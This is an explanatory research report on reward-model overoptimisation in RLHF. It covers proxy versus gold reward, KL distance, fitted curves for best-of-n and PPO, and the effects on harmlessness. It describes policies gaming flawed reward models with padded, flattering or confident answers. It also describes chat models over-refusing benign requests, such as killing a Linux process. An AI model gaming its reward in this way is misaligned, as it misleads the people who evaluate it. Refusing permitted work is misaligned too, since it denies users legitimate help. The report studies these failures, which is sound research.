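# Reward-model overoptimisation against KL distance, and what happens to harmlessness past the peak

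## What are proxy reward, gold reward, KL distance and harmlessness?

Reward-model overoptimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second model fitted to people's judgements of which responses are better. The responses improve at first, but if training goes on long enough, the reward model's score often keeps rising while the responses get worse, as measured by a more reliable judge's score. Researchers study this by plotting both scores against KL distance, a measure of how far training has moved the model from where it began. Such training can also damage harmlessness, roughly the property of not giving dangerous help or offensive content, which may start to decline at a different point from other aspects of quality.

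### Training on human preferences

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described the three-step version that became standard.

A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions about other capitals. Developers therefore start with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, about ten thousand of them in the early recipes. The resulting model is called the initial policy. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term, and here it means the language model viewed as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible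 response to a given prompt.

Next come the comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train the reward model, usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

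$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Under the formula, the chance that a person picks the higher-scoring response is 73% if the two scores are one point apart and 88% if they are two points apart. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and a reward of 3 can't be interpreted without knowing the initial policy's score.

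The choices are noisy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with the paid workers who made the comparisons about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even a reward model that predicted these workers' choices perfectly would therefore differ somewhat from anyone's considered view of a good response.

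In the third step the developers raise the policy's score. One way is reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes that response more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. The alternative is best-of-n, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The developers draw n responses from the initial policy, score them all with the reward model and keep the one with the highest score.

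According to Lambert's September 2026 edition, leading models now go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can't check whether a response is tactful or safe in the same way, so developers still need a less exact way to judge those qualities.

### KL distance

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimised policy π from the initial policy π₀ is, for one prompt,

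$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

and the figure for a whole model is the average over prompts. Suppose someone asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer, and suppose only three responses are possible.

| Response | Initial probability | Optimised probability | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.18 |
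| Bare command | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = −0.14 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) = 1.08 |

The total is 0.75 nats. Nats are the units for natural logarithms, as bits are for logarithms to base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising e to the KL distance shows how many times more probable a typical response from the optimised policy is than it was before optimisation, on a geometric average. That ratio is about 2.1 at 0.75 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats.

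KL distance is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because swapping the two policies in the formula changes the sum, in this case to 0.56. Lambert calls this use of "distance" colloquial. In work on overoptimisation, the optimised policy normally comes first. With that order, KL distance rises sharply if the optimised policy puts probability on responses that the initial policy rarely gave, but dropping responses that the initial policy often gave adds little.

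KL distance doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. It would still be 0.75 if the 0.6 probability had gone to a brilliant answer that used to be rare. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that a policy can drift in directions that don't affect any reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget (the largest KL distance a developer allows).

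A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so in reinforcement learning researchers estimate KL distance from samples. For best-of-n they generally use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. This formula can be badly off. In the Linux example, if the refusal gets the highest score, best-of-100 returns it almost every time. The true KL distance is then log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, but the formula gives 3.6. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs similar cases, in which the true value levels off until sampling turns up the next, rarer high-scoring response. The formula is more accurate for long, open-ended responses, where no single response has much probability. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to make the same progress,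 and they advise against using KL distance to compare the two methods.

Plots often have the square root of KL distance, written d, on the horizontal axis because reward plotted against d is close to a straight line for small changes in probability. In the same example, shifting one percentage point of probability from the full explanation to the refusal gives a KL distance of 0.00058 nats. Shifting two points gives 0.0023, about four times as much, so d roughly doubles. The change in average reward exactly doubles, because average reward is a probability-weighted sum. Bai and colleagues used this argument to explain the nearly straight lines they saw through much of their training runs, and took the fit as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region of small changes.

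Theory also gives an upper bound of the same shape. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain in reward cannot exceed a multiple of d if very high rewards are rare enough under the initial policy (the reward distribution must have tails at least as thin as a bell curve's). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also notes a square-root limit on the gain in true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the best achievable gain under a KL penalty depends on the sum of the divergences in both directions, so two policies at the same d can differ in how much reward was available to them.

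A KL penalty is a term proportional to KL distance that developers subtract from the reward to discourage the policy from straying. It can be very small. Bai and colleagues multiplied KL distance by 0.001, and their runs typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. They thought it might have been unnecessary.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the peak

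Proxy reward is the output of the reward model in the third step, the score that training or selection pushes up. Gold reward is the score from a more trusted judge that stands for true quality in an experiment. Collecting enough human judgements to fit a curve is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a synthetic set-up with a model as the judge. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against the small models. The large model could cheaply score every policy throughout optimisation.

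The gold reward is itself an approximation of human judgement. The large model that assigns it learned from human comparisons and makes errors, so a fall in gold reward shows that the policy's responses got worse by that model's standard. Showing that people would also judge them worse requires separate evidence.

Overoptimisation is the stretch in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls, and the peak is the KL distance at which gold reward is highest. If four checkpoints have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gold rewards of 0, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.7, the peak is at the third checkpoint, and overoptimisation begins there. Between the second and third checkpoints, proxy reward rises by 1 and gold reward by only 0.3, but the policy is still getting better. Some authors use the word more loosely. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimised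 against only one, and called a policy over-optimised once that model's score pulled away from the other's.

Gao and colleagues present overoptimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This differs from overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task by the same measure. An overoptimised policy's proxy reward can be just as high on new prompts, because the policy has learned a general way of scoring well on a flawed measure. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Overfitting can still contribute to the problem, since a reward model can overfit its own comparison data, which is one source of the errors that a policy later exploits.

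### Harmlessness and its two failures

The term "harmlessness" comes from a framework in which an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a harmless assistant as one that always tries to avoid doing anything that harms the people it serves. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises the idea more concretely, saying that the assistant should not cause offence or provide dangerous assistance. The second wording is more useful for measurement, because one can give a model a dangerous request and check whether its response would help. Harmlessness in this sense is separate from how useful the response is.

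A model can fail by giving instructions for a crime or producing abuse, or by over-refusing, which means turning down or evading a request that was safe to answer. Lambert reproduces a 2023 response from the period of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, in which the model declined to help someone kill a Linux process because harming "any other living being" would be wrong, and a similar one from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 later that year. He warns against blaming RLHF alone, since system prompts and the developers' guidelines for training data also shaped the responses, and he reports that such refusals have since become less prominent.

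This report counts over-refusal under harmlessness because over-refusal and compliance with dangerous requests both depend on where a model draws the line between safe and dangerous requests, and moving that line to reduce one error tends to increase the other. Over-refusal could also fall under helpfulness, since the framework defines helpfulness to include answering all non-harmful questions.

The way developers collect harmlessness data adds to the difficulty. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues asked workers to bring the model ordinary tasks and pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the *more harmful* response, which the reward model then learned to score lower. Because each conversation continued from the worker's choice, helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went along, while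 harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. The harmlessness dataset therefore had plenty of examples of what to avoid but few of a skilful reply to a dangerous request. It was also smaller, with about 44,000 comparisons against about 118,000 for helpfulness, and came almost entirely from the earliest model.

The two kinds of judgement can conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on only one of the datasets, it did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on the mixture could learn both, but it still produced a single score, and a single score can hide very different behaviour. For example, on a test with 50 dangerous prompts and 50 safe ones, a policy that answers everything and a policy that refuses everything each handle 50 correctly. If the test has 10 dangerous prompts and 90 safe ones, the policy that answers everything scores 90 while still helping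 with every dangerous request. If all the prompts are dangerous, the policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

Telling these policies apart requires measuring both the share of dangerous prompts that get a harmful answer and the share of safe prompts that get a refusal. Either can worsen during training while the average gold reward over all prompts keeps rising, so the peak of a general gold reward does not by itself show when harmlessness was best.

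## How does gold reward change as the policy moves away from its starting point?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, average gold reward rises quickly as the policy moves away from its starting point, then peaks and falls. Two short formulas, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning, fit these curves well.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues reused the prompts and training recipe of InstructGPT. Their initial policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, and their gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons, labelling the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had none of the random noise found in human choices. They held back a tenth of the comparisons for testing. The proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two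 smaller proxies but excluded them because they barely beat guessing.

They optimised policies against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO. Only one set of runs used a KL penalty. Afterwards they shifted every reward scale so the initial policy averaged 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, gold reward can vary erratically as n grows. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", where a 12-million-parameter proxy chooses among responses from the smaller policy.

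| n | Response with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | Description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | Definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | Definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 returns the right answer, but further sampling replaces it with wrong ones that the proxy scores higher. The judge also wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge.

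### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To plot best-of-n on the same kind of axis as reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues needed its KL distance for each n. They used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which follows from a short argument about ranks. Let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance between the two rank distributions is

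$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals −1/n. The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats once n is large, so best-of-n becomes very expensive as a way of moving far from the initial policy.

The argument treats every rank as a different response, so the formula is inaccurate when one response is common, as in the Linux example. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula never underestimates the true KL distance and overestimates it by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response has a probability above about one in 20 million.

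This correction affects the position of the best-of-n curve more than its shape. Gao and colleagues computed each KL distance directly from n, so their fit can also be used to predict gold reward from n, whatever the true distances were. Plotting the true distances would leave the peak at the same n but might move it to a smaller KL distance.

### The two fitted curves

With d as the square root of KL distance, Gao and colleagues fitted average gold reward R by

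$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α sets how steeply gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many hump-shaped curves, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula accurately predicted the new gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each run and checked the extrapolation against the rest, but they had not chosen the formula before seeing the data.

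The reinforcement learning formula also fails very close to the initial policy. Its slope, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches 0, but the actual slope can't. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the problem, but Gao and colleagues found that this version extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which required a third coefficient, but the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

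Proxy reward was harder to predict. It seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d at large distances, but a straight line predicted it poorly, and the fits underestimated it when extended to larger KL distances. The formulas can therefore predict the peak in gold reward better than the gap between proxy and gold reward.

### Where gold reward peaks

At the peak the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

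$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The peak is at d = α/2β, though a chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives this as the maximum gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL distance of 4 nats.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
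| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-16 gets 90% of the available gain with about a ninth of the samples needed to reach the peak. Gold reward returns to its starting value at d = 4 (16 nats), which would take about 24 million samples by the formula.

For reinforcement learning, setting the slope α − β − β log d to zero gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = d^*\left(\alpha - \beta\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)\right) = \beta d^*$$

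With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the ratio α/β is 2.5 and gold reward peaks at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, which is a KL distance of 20 nats. Gold reward at the peak is 0.24 × 4.48 = 1.08. It falls back to zero at d = 12.2, or 148 nats.

The location of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small errors in the coefficients can move it a long way. If β were 0.20 in this example instead of 0.24, the peak would be at 55 nats instead of 20. The same proportional change to β in the best-of-n example would move that peak only from 4 nats to 5.8. A developer who estimated α and β from early checkpoints could therefore badly misjudge the KL distance at which to stop.

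Missing the peak does less harm than this suggests, at least to average gold reward. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a policy keeps 92% of the maximum gain at twice the peak's KL distance and 95% at half the peak's KL distance, whatever the coefficients. For best-of-n, the figures are 83% and 91%. The reinforcement learning curve is so flat near its peak that noisy measurements may not locate the peak precisely.

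### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues first varied the proxy's size, keeping the number of training comparisons at 90,000 and the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so they could hold it constant and describe the whole effect of size as a fall in β as the proxy grew. If α stays the same and β falls, the peak formula gives a higher peak at a greater KL distance.

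Gao and colleagues measured this pattern over a thousandfold range of proxy sizes, all small by current standards. If the coefficient kept falling in proportion to the logarithm of size, it would eventually reach zero, and the formula would then have no peak. That is a reason to distrust the trend far outside the measured range, and their results alone can't establish that a large enough proxy would be safe to optimise indefinitely.

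Training proxies on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Larger proxies improved faster beyond that threshold but didn't need many fewer comparisons to reach it. This last result conflicted with some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and Gao and colleagues thought it might be peculiar to their set-up.

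They also checked whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps. Random guessing gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, with the same number of steps as the four passes, lowered it to 0.655, so the proxies needed new comparisons and gained little from repetition.

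In a comparison of the two policy sizes, the 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's errors more. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are far less capable than current models.

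### Why KL distance can't compare the two methods

Reinforcement learning needs more KL distance than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to push it past its peak, because the two methods change the policy differently. Best-of-n selects from the initial policy's responses, so its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning starts each update from the previous policy, and Gao and colleagues found that its KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a KL penalty.

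Later theory supports the view that best-of-n uses KL distance efficiently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-n's win rate, the probability that one of its responses outscores one from the initial policy, is always within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same KL distance. In May 2026, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reported a similar result for average reward on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum at each KL distance, while PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed well below it.

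The error in the best-of-n formula can't explain this difference, because the formula overstates how far best-of-n moves from the starting policy. Correcting it would make best-of-n look even more efficient.

A KL budget that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, and could be well past its peak by then, as in the illustrative table above.

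When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance, the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n matched more closely. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Its larger KL distance therefore doesn't indicate that its policies are worse.

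Both fitted formulas have a single peak, a shape with some theoretical support. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. One condition is that stronger optimisation consistently shifts probability towards responses with higher proxy rewards. Best-of-n meets this condition by construction, but a reinforcement learning run may not.

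### A limit on the gain from any proxy

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, started from a simplified model of the problem and asked how much gold reward any method could gain. Let K be the KL distance, μ the initial policy's average gold reward and Δ the gain over μ. Suppose the initial policy's gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much the average of any quantity f can differ between two policies:

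$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^f\right]$$

Now let f be t(R − μ), where R is gold reward and t is any positive number. The left side becomes tΔ. For a bell curve, the logarithm on the right equals t²σ²/2. Dividing both sides by t gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is

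$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Mroueh had proved the same limit. The gain can't exceed 2.8 standard deviations at 4 nats, or 4.5 at 10 nats. A perfect reward model would come close to these limits. For example, the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit at the corresponding distance of 5.9 nats is 3.44.

The limit also shows that the flaw in the reinforcement learning formula matters little in practice. In the earlier example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, if σ is 1, the formula exceeds the limit only at KL distances below about 0.001 nats.

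Since σ√(2K) always rises with K, it can't explain a peak. Aouad and colleagues therefore added a second limit, which comes from the amount of preference data. In their model there is a large pool of possible responses with independent gold rewards, and a random fraction p of the pool is suitable for any given prompt. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses. The policy has learned nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. That leaves at most about 2pM suitable responses that the data can help to rank, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve also has a limited average. Together the two limits are

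$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

They also constructed a dataset, a proxy and an initial policy that achieve a gain of the same order, so the greatest achievable gain grows, up to constant factors, as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. They advise letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify a budget about 2.3 nats larger.

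The theory, however, predicts that gold reward plateaus rather than falls. The constructed proxy gives each response its average gold reward given the comparisons, which is the best estimate from that data. When a policy optimises such a proxy, its expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger KL budget can't lower gold reward on average. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy systematically misjudges responses.

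### Testing the effect of preference data

To test the predicted effect of M, Aouad and colleagues repeated the synthetic design with newer and larger models. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192.

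The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak reward that each of four possible curves accounts for. Each fit used ten proxies of the same size with different amounts of data. "Noisy" labels are chosen at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, and about a third of them differed from the noiseless ones.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
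| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) specifically. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a straight line when plotted against log M, departing from one by only about 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests could not distinguish √(log M) from a straight line in log M for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, but they favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

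The numbers of prompts and training updates also grew with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. They made one pass through the data and updated the proxy once per 600 comparisons, so the number of updates rose from one to 500. Some of the improvement could come from more varied prompts or longer training, although Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that extra steps alone would add little.

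Real gold rewards didn't quite follow a bell curve either. Their distribution had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts examined. The logarithmic pattern appeared anyway, so it may not depend closely on the bell-curve assumption.

Aouad and colleagues used reweighting instead of reinforcement learning as their second optimisation method. They kept the same 8,192 responses and gave each a weight that rose exponentially with its proxy reward, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The fits were nearly identical to those for best-of-n. But neither method trained a policy or generated responses beyond those the initial policy had already written. Reweighting 8,192 equally weighted responses can't produce a KL distance above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and best-of-8,192 reaches about 8, so the experiments did not test larger distances. Aouad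 and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

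## Does the same rise and fall appear with human judges and other training methods?

In two experiments, from 2020 and 2023, human judges saw responses improve and then get worse. GPT-4 judgements show the same pattern for policies trained without a separate reward model. A few tests found no fall, though some covered only short KL distances.

These tests matter because a gold reward model may share the proxy's errors. If both give high scores to long, confident responses, the two scores can rise together while people find the responses worse. The gold model's own errors, such as its preference for the pothole in the riddle, can also make its score fall when people wouldn't find the responses worse.

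### Human comparisons of summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They used PPO to optimise several policies against one reward model. Each policy had a different KL penalty, so the policies ended up at different KL distances. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

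Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers preferred the policy less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually policies with higher proxy rewards did worse with the labellers. Careless labelling is an unlikely explanation, because the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

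Each point on this curve is a separate policy trained with its own penalty, so the curve doesn't trace a single training run. The task is also unusually easy to judge, because a labeller can check a summary against the post.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a formula that measures word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with their reward models, so overoptimisation also happens with rewards that aren't learned. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the initial models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. An automatic judge that works on the initial policy's responses can therefore become useless once the policy has been trained.

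### Human and simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran a similar test on general instructions. They started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and optimised it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-n responses. They measured quality as the win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003.

The experiment used three kinds of annotator. In each version, the same kind of annotator supplied the comparisons for the reward model and later judged the policies. The middle column of the table shows how often a new judgement differed from the majority of three judgements from the same source.

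| Annotators | Disagreement with the majority | Win rate as proxy reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Rises, then falls |
| 13 simulated annotators, built from several models and prompts | 43% when labelling, 26% when judging | Rises, then falls |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | Rises without a fall |

Dubois and colleagues deliberately flipped a quarter of the simulated annotators' labels, so these annotators disagreed more when labelling. The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). High agreement on individual comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reproduce the fall that appears with human judges.

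Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can exploit more. When they varied the simulation, overoptimisation was strongest with both flipped labels and 13 annotators, but it also seemed to occur with flipped labels alone. But label noise can't be necessary, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with noiseless labels.

Switching to GPT-4 changed both the training labels and the judge. The more consistent labels may have delayed the peak, or GPT-4 may have missed flaws that people would notice. A human evaluation supports the first explanation. The policy trained on GPT-4 labels won 50% of comparisons, against 43% for the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels and 44% for the initial policy. But the evaluation compared only one checkpoint from each run, so it can't show whether people would have seen a later fall.

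These experiments use proxy reward as the horizontal axis, so they don't show the KL distance at which the peak occurs. The crowdworkers also had a bias. They tended to prefer longer responses, and the average length rose from 278 characters for the initial policy to 570 for best-of-16. A human win rate can therefore overstate the improvement if the reward model has learned the same preference.

### Crowdworker ratings that fell short of the prediction

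Bai and colleagues compared snapshots taken during the training of 52-billion-parameter policies. At each turn of a conversation, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses, each from a different snapshot. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being chosen. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so they could convert the reward model's scores into predicted Elo scores.

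Bai and colleagues found that Elo scores based on crowdworkers' judgments improved significantly during training, but by much less than predicted. This gap is weaker evidence of overoptimisation than a fall in human ratings would be.

Much of the gap arose because the predictions were based on single responses added to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the snapshots themselves. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, the predicted Elo scores moved much closer to the real ones.

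They also considered whether score differences can be added together. If three snapshots are spaced two points apart, the formula predicts that the better of two neighbours wins 88% of the time and that the best beats the worst 98% of the time. Real choices may not follow that pattern. However, using only the reward model's choices, not the size of the score differences, changed the result little. The remaining gap is consistent with a reward model that overrates the trained policies.

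In a separate test with best-of-n, the crowdworkers' helpfulness ratings kept rising up to n = 64. By the usual formula, this is a KL distance of only about 3.2 nats, so the test doesn't show what happens with more optimisation.

### Two reward models trained on separate data

Bai and colleagues ran a test that needed no new human judgements, using two reward models fitted to separate halves of the data. They optimised the policies against the "train" model and used the "test" model only to score the results. Because the zero of each reward scale is arbitrary, they first subtracted each model's average score on a common set of responses from its scores.

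The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the test model gave the policy lower scores. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter test model.

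This test detects errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on, but not errors that both models share. If the crowdworkers consistently favoured flattering responses, both models would learn that preference, and their scores would keep rising together as the policy became more flattering. Bai and colleagues caution that the models' failures may be correlated. They also limited responses to 32 tokens in these experiments, which left little room for a policy to gain reward by padding.

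A gap between the two scores is therefore a useful warning, but finding no gap is weak evidence that people would approve of the policy.

### The nearly straight line between reward and d

In the same experiments, reward rose almost in proportion to d for much of training, and policies of different sizes trained with the same reward model followed roughly parallel lines. The small-change argument from the Linux example also gives the slope of these lines.

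Suppose training multiplies the initial probability of each response y by 1 + εh(y), where ε is small and h averages zero under the initial policy. The average reward then changes by ε Cov(h, r), where Cov is the covariance under the initial policy. The KL distance is approximately ε²Var(h)/2, because the terms proportional to ε cancel. Eliminating ε gives

$$\Delta r \approx \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,r)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h)}}\,d$$

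The slope is zero only if the change in the policy is unrelated to reward. Nobody had optimised the initial policy for this reward, so Bai and colleagues expected some small changes to raise it.

However, the straight lines don't prove that training stayed in the region of small changes, because a straight line can continue well beyond it. For example, if rewards follow a bell curve and training reweights responses optimally for a KL penalty, the gain equals the earlier limit of σ√(2K), or σ√2 × d, at every distance, including 10 nats and more.

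The straight line also describes the reward model's scores, so it doesn't establish that people see steady improvement. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, extended the calculation to human ratings. If the optimised policy favours responses in proportion to their proxy reward, the average human rating J initially rises by

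$$\Delta J \approx \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J\,d$$

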